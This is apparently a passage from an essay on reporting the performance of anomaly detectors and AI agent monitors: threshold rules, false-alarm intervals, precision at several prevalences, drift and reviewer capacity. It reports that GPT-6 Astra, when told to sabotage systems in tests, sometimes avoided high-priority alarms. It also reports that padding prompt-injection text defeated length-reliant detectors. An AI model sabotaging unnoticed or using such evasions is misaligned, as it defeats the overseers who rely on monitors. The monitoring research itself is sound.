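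A safety report should give the rule the developers used to set the threshold, and they must not use the test data to set it. A developer who puts the threshold just above the highest normal score in the test set will always report zero false alarms. Deng avoids this by using separate sets of normal images to build the detector, set the threshold and measure the false-alarm rate.

A report needs to give an interval for the false-alarm rate and break the rate down by group of inputs. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a security system for AI agents, reports a false-alarm rate of 0% because the system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. With only 50 actions, the true rate could be as high as 5.8%. In the strictest configuration, the system blocked 18 of the 50, and 14 of those blocks came from a classifier that misclassified ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, as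 attacks. This cause is visible in a breakdown by type of action but not in the overall rate of 36%. The default configuration bypasses the classifier for the actions it tends to misjudge, so a report also needs to measure detection in the configuration that users will get.

A safety report should give a separate detection rate for each type of anomaly, because an average applies only to the mix of anomalies in the test. A ROC curve lets readers consider other thresholds if its false-alarm axis is logarithmic. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, each factor of ten takes up a fifth of the width, so the low rates that matter are visible. The curve should stop at the lowest false-alarm rate that the test has enough normal inputs to estimate.

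The developer can use the two error rates to calculate precision and the number of alarms per day. The report should give both for several prevalences, since a single assumed prevalence could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

A report should also say what happens when the normal inputs change, how anyone would notice, and how often such warnings are false. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes 800 tests in which the inputs to a safety classifier changed partway through. The system detected 91.5% of the changes, but it raised an alarm in 5.6% of the matching runs without a change. In 86.8% of the tests, it detected the change and raised no alarm in the matching run.

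The last two items are the number of alarms that staff can review and what happens after each alarm. Cunningham and colleagues explain that their first classifier can flag more traffic because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. OpenAI's internal monitor pages the security team only for issues it assigns the highest priority. In tests where OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sabotage the company's systems, the model sometimes avoided triggering a highest-priority alarm. Whether such a case counts as a miss depends on how quickly somebody reads the lower-priority alarms.

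If an alarm directs a person to part of an input, the report should include a test of the location too. Deng checked whether the regions that triggered alarms overlapped the defects in factory images. For one type of image, one detector raised an alarm and pointed to the defect in 68.7% of the defective images. When he compared the same alarms with defect positions from other images, the figure was 68.0%. The defects tended to appear in similar places, so an inspector would have learned almost nothing about a particular defect from the highlighted region.

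### The seven recommendations from the agent audit

Abbasi and colleagues end with seven recommendations for evaluating agent monitors, most of which fit the list above. They ask researchers to set thresholds without test data and to report precision at a fixed threshold and stated prevalences, the mix of normal sessions behind each precision figure, and error rates for each kind of session. They want developers' ready-made monitors tested the same way, including each monitor's own rule for raising alarms. They also ask researchers to report what share of the tool calls in a test used tools seen in training, as a measure of drift for agents.

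They suggest prevalences from 1% to 10%, where the size of their test sets determines the lower end. Results in that range can be far too optimistic when anomalies are rarer. A detector that catches 33% of anomalies and falsely flags 0.01% of normal inputs has a precision of 97% at a prevalence of 1%, but only 25% at one in 10,000. Their recommendations also leave out review capacity, which a researcher usually can't know.

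Two of the recommendations concern whether a benchmark tests the right thing. The first is to include a simple baseline that uses only a session's content and to alter cues that an attacker controls. The second is to check, when a detector fails on a new benchmark, whether it could have learned the task on that benchmark.

A safety report should also include the baseline. A developer is likely to take normal inputs from live traffic and write the attacks for the test, so a detector may learn to recognize the test material. In two of the eleven audited evaluations, the normal and anomalous sessions came from different sources. On AgentDojo, a rule that looks for five fixed phrases from the attacks has an AUROC of 0.998. If such a rule does as well as the developer's monitor, the test hasn't shown that the monitor would catch a differently worded attack.

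### The activation-distance detector as an example

The table gives these items for the activation-distance detector at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, on a stream of 1,000,000 inputs a day. The detection rates come from the model with two bell curves, and the camera and the staffing are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit scored | one image, with at most one alarm each |
| Normal data | 100,000 images from the live stream, checked by staff, 1% of them from an older camera |
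| Threshold rule | flag any image that scores above the tenth-highest of those 100,000 |
| False-alarm rate | 1 in 10,000, with nine calibration sets in ten giving between 0.5 and 1.6; about 0.4% for the older camera and 0.006% for the rest |
| Detection rate | 33% for the known type of anomaly (100 of 300 examples, 95% interval 28% to 39%); 4% for a type that scores 2 standard deviations above normal on average |
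| Low end of the ROC curve | 83% detection at 1% false alarms, 58% at 0.1%, 33% at 0.01% |
| Alarms per day and precision | 434 and 77% at one anomaly per 1,000; 133 and 25% at one per 10,000; 103 and 3% at one per 100,000 |
| After drift | if normal scores rise by half a standard deviation, about 670 alarms a day and a precision of 5% |
| Review capacity | 480 alarms a day, at one minute each |
| Action on an alarm | hold the image until a person has checked it |

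With 100 anomalies a day and a precision of 25%, one person can check all 133 alarms in just over two hours. At the threshold used for FPR95, precision is 0.19%, and checking the alarms would take 104 people.

The table would also show an operator that the detector misses two thirds of the known anomalies and nearly all of a subtler type. A moderate drift would produce more alarms than the staff can check. The older camera causes about 40 of the 100 false alarms, so a separate threshold for it might be worthwhile.

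Checking 100,000 calibration images at one minute each takes 1,667 hours, or about ten months of one person's work. Even then, when one image in 10,000 is an anomaly, precision can be anywhere from about 19% to 34%, depending on which images happen to be in the calibration set. The developer could check fewer images and report a wider interval.

### Objections to publishing these figures

Developers who don't know the prevalence can report the prevalence at which half of the alarms would be correct. For the detector in the table, that is about one anomaly per 3,300 inputs, while at the FPR95 threshold it is one in 20. An operator who expects anomalies to be rarer than the reported prevalence should expect most alarms to be false. Once the detector is running, staff can also estimate precision directly by reviewing a random sample of alarms.

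A developer can publish a rate per 1,000 inputs without revealing its traffic volume, which may be commercially sensitive. Anthropic has published refusal rates for live traffic, so at least one large developer considers this acceptable. Privacy is a harder problem. OpenAI has promised some customers not to retain their data, so it can't always explain in detail why the monitor stopped a conversation. Reviewers presumably can't judge all of those alarms afterwards either, so any published precision might have to exclude them. The report should then give the share of traffic that the precision figure covers.

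A more serious concern is that published details could help attackers. Abbasi and colleagues found that some of their detectors relied on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent. Adding 1,200 characters to the text that carried the attack cut the logistic regression's detection rate from 77.1% to 3.3% and the neural network's from 68.2% to zero, though they didn't check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent. An attacker who knew that the detectors relied on length could exploit this, but could not have learned it from the overall error rates and the rule for setting the threshold.

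Detection rates by type of attack are riskier to publish, because they show which attacks are likely to succeed. A developer can give those rates to outside auditors and publish only a summary. OpenAI already keeps some details of its safeguards out of the public card, and it let outside testers see which stage of the system had blocked an attack. None of this applies to anomalies without an attacker, such as a failing sensor.

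Researchers still need a single number to compare methods. They can use average precision at a stated prevalence if everyone uses the same normal inputs. At 2% prevalence on AgentDrift, Abbasi and colleagues report an average precision of 0.23 for the logistic regression, 0.38 for the neural network that reads calls in order and 0.98 for the text classifier, while random scores would get about 0.02. But the text classifier did no better than chance on AgentDojo, so its 0.98 could not replace error rates measured on the developer's own traffic in a safety report.
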